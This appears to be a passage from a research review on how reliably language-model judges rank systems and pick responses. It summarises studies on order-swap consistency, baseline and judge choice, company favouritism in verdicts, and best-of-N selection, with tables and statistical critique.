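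They then had six real judges rank 200 of the teacher-rated school texts, from the CLEAR collection, and 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which people had scored from 1 to 6. Each judge saw each pair in both orders. The correlations in the table are Spearman correlations with the human ranking.

| Judge | Same verdict after a swap, CLEAR | Ranking correlation, CLEAR | Same verdict after a swap, ASAP | Ranking correlation, ASAP |
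|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 0.69 | 79% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 0.83 | 73% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 0.76 | 78% | 0.73 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 0.79 | 83% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 0.68 | 34% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 0.83 | 84% | 0.74 |

Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on 22% of the CLEAR pairs when the order of the texts was swapped, and picked the first text both times on nearly all the others. Yet its ranking correlated 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's. Contradictory verdicts count as a tie when both orders are combined, so the ranking came from the pairs on which Gemma was consistent. If Gemma judged all 19,900 possible pairs and was consistent on 22% of them, each text would have about 44 consistent verdicts.

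These results show that a judge with a very high flip rate can produce a useful ranking. They are weaker evidence that flip rates are poor predictors of ranking accuracy in general. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, overall consistency had a correlation of 0.56 with ranking accuracy. That is not statistically significant, but 12 points are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Gemma-3-4B also had the lowest ranking correlation on both collections, though only slightly. Consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs correlated much more strongly with ranking accuracy, at 0.90.

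Both collections are educational, and the open-weight judges have at most 14 billion parameters. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more when people compare leading models of similar quality.

### Rankings that match known accuracy

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether ranking models by pairwise verdicts matches ranking them by correct answers. They took five benchmarks with known answers and had 10 to 27 models answer each one in free text. A judge that didn't see the correct answers compared pairs of responses, and a Bradley-Terry model turned its verdicts into scores.

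With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the Spearman correlation with the accuracy ranking was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, and 91% to 94% of model pairs were in the right order. The fifth benchmark was SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. For four judges that could answer fewer than 10% of those questions themselves, the next table compares pairwise verdicts with marking each answer as correct or incorrect. The percentages of model pairs are converted from Kendall's tau.

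| Judge | Own accuracy | Model pairs in the right order, from comparisons | Model pairs in the right order, from marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 78% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 85% | 83% |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 58% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.6% | 62% | 84% |

Remeli and Hardt conclude that comparisons are generally the safer method with a weak judge, because they did better than marking for three of the four judges. But a random order of the 11 models would get 50% of the pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. The comparison rankings from Phi-4 and Gemma are therefore consistent with random order. Only the two gpt-oss judges show that a weak judge can rank well on this benchmark.

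Part of the success on the other benchmarks comes from a surface feature, repetition. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. Rankings from those pairs alone still had an average tau of 0.68, partly because weaker models often repeat themselves after their final answer, which makes judges less likely to choose those answers.

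Remeli and Hardt added repetition to answers from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. When the first answer repeated itself, the judge, o3, chose it 29% of the time instead of 65%. On pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. Repetition is a useful clue as long as inaccurate answers tend to be more repetitive, but a developer could move a model up the ranking by removing repetition from its answers without making them more accurate.

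The models also differed widely. The starting pool included both Qwen3 0.6B and Claude Opus 4, and the researchers dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. On the one benchmark where they checked, keeping those models lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Comparing every pair of systems takes a lot of computation, so many benchmarks compare each system only with one baseline. This works best if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

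*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Across four groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

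The researchers found no cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences between whole models, but the win rates from its judgments weren't exactly consistent. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. If the results were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 72%.

Small differences like this can change a ranking. When each of 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. That figure overstates the problem, because a model that moved one place once counts as changed, and some moves come from sampling error. Replacing the single baseline with a full round-robin and a Bradley-Terry model raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863, after a correction for length. That puts four more of the 190 model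 pairs in the same order as the human ranking.

The strength of the baseline matters even if preferences are transitive. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried each of 22 models as the baseline on Arena-Hard-v2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and compared each ranking with one based on all 231 model pairs. The two rankings differed in the order of about 5 pairs when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and about 21 when it was o3, the strongest.

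As the baseline, o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts. If two models both lose to the baseline, the prompt gives little or no information about which of them is better. On average, only 45% of prompts separated two given models when o3 was the baseline, compared with 61% for o3-mini. The researchers estimate that detecting a 55% win rate among the prompts that do separate two models would take 1,372 prompts with o3 as the baseline, even with a one-sided test. They found that the choice of baseline affected the ranking about as much as the choice of judge.

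### Rankings that depend on the judge

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of harm. Han and Kim registered their predictions, then had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses from nine systems. Visitors had already voted on these pairs. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and Han and Kim counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

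The second column of the table is calculated from the published kappas and tie rates, and the last column from Kendall's tau, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

| Judge | Matched the voter when it chose a winner | Consistent in both orders | System pairs out of order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 85.8% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 83.0% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 87.6% | 6 |
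| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63% | 89.4% | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54% | 78.5% | 15 |

Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The most consistent judge, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't produce the most accurate ranking, which fits Brocai and Becker's argument. A random ranking would put 18 of the 36 pairs out of order on average, so GPT-6 Luna's ranking was little better than chance.

The choice of judge mattered more than the sample size. On 23 pairs of systems, the voters preferred one side by at least 60 to 40. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the voters' favorite on 22 of those pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. Even with the largest samples tested, which had up to 100 verdicts, Opus failed to do so on 8 pairs and Luna on 16.

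The judges favored particular companies' systems. In pairs with one Anthropic system, Luna scored that system an average of 24.5 points higher than voters did, enough to turn a 40% win rate into 64.5%. Opus favored its own company's systems by 10 points and marked Alibaba's down by 19 points. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

Two judges could agree and still be wrong. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs, and one of those conclusions was wrong. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna left 8 conclusions, of which 7 were right. The second judge helped mainly by screening out Luna's errors.

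The study measures agreement with casual voters in 2025, not correctness. Han and Kim suggest, but didn't test, that the larger Claude models may have agreed with voters less often because they gave more weight to accuracy than to presentation. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its performance. The study also used only one prompt, and nine systems are too few for a precise rank correlation. But without human votes, a researcher couldn't have known that Flash-Lite's ranking matched the voters' and Luna's didn't.

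### Inconsistency among similar responses

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test that measures a judge's consistency without labels for which answer is better. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares all 15 pairs of six answers in both orders. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

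| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy | Inconsistent pairs, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Feng and colleagues say that the top models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Their results table supports this for Gemini but shows a much higher rate for GPT-5-Chat.

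They also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking of the six answers. The average for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version was 4.1. If the answers have a true order, at least that many verdicts per question must be wrong on average, so the model's error rate was at least about 14%.

Graduate students were inconsistent on 33.2% of hard pairs. However, a different person judged each order of a pair, so this figure includes disagreement between people. It doesn't show that one person would be less consistent than Gemini.

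Across 13 judges, inconsistency on the easy version correlated with the error rate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs (Spearman correlation 0.80), so consistency can separate very good judges from very bad ones. Brocai and Becker's objection applies mainly to judges that are closer in quality, and to people who need an accurate ranking rather than correct individual verdicts.

Inconsistency fell by 16% when the judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair. Feng and colleagues infer that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair.

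Errors on such similar answers may do little damage to rankings of whole systems. But a developer who samples several responses from one model and shows the user the best one has only similar answers to choose from.

### Choosing the best of several responses

When a judge chooses a response to a single prompt, its errors can't average out over other prompts. If it chooses between two responses, and its accuracy a doesn't depend on how much the responses differ in quality, its expected gain over random choice is 2a − 1 times that of a perfect judge. That is 10% of the perfect judge's gain at 55% accuracy, 40% at 70%, and 70% at 85%.

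*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the top-scored response captured only 21% of the possible gain. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

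Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, because the judge gave higher scores on prompts where every model responded well and lower scores where every model responded poorly. That doesn't help it choose among responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of pairs. Landesberg used the reference scores supplied with the dataset, so any errors in them make the judge look less accurate.

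Asking GPT-5 to directly compare two responses reduced ties from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs. With ties settled by coin flip, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, and the share of the gain captured rose from 21% to 61%, as the formula predicts. The set included 500 pairs with a deliberately bad response, which made both results look better.

The improvement didn't carry over to a stricter test with four responses. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini captured 26% of the gain when it scored the responses and 12% when it compared all six pairs. Scoring also did better with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Both samples are small, but the results show that a method that works for two responses needs a separate test for four.

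Using a judge to pick a response can give worse output than using no judge. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, judges chose among ten responses. One was the model's greedy response, generated by always taking the most likely next token, and the rest were random samples. The greedy response is the natural alternative to using a judge because it tends to be better than a random sample. On the benchmark's scale, always taking the greedy response scores 0, perfect selection scores 1, and random choice scores −0.19.

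Prometheus-2 7B scored −0.11, so using it was better than choosing at random but worse than using the greedy response without sampling. Skywork's 8B and 70B judges scored 0.04 and 0.18, although their accuracies on RewardBench differed by only about four percentage points. Most judges lowered the quality of code. In mathematics, no judge reliably beat taking the most common final answer among the ten responses, which needs no judge. These judges are older, but comparison with the greedy response remains a useful check for newer ones.

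### Which uses tolerate a weak judge

A weak judge can sort systems or texts that differ a lot if there are many prompts, each pair appears in both orders, and the judge's errors don't favor particular systems. A developer with 20 versions of a model could use a cheap judge to discard the clearly worst ones. Gemma-3-4B's ranking of school texts suggests that this can work even when the judge often contradicts itself.

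Choosing between two leading systems is much harder. If A truly wins 52% of prompts, a judge with 80% accuracy will pick A on 51.2% of them. That lead disappears if the judge is 2.4 percentage points more accurate on the prompts B wins than on the prompts A wins. More verdicts from the same judge can't reveal this imbalance, so the decision needs human votes or checkable answers on some of the same prompts.

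Choosing one response for a user requires a judge that is accurate on similar responses to the same prompt. A judge may lack that accuracy even if it has a high correlation over a whole dataset or ranks systems accurately. The same concern applies when a judge supplies rewards for training, since many training methods also compare responses to a single prompt, though Landesberg didn't test training. A developer can measure how much better the judge's choices are than the greedy responses on a sample of real prompts, and do without the judge if they are no better.
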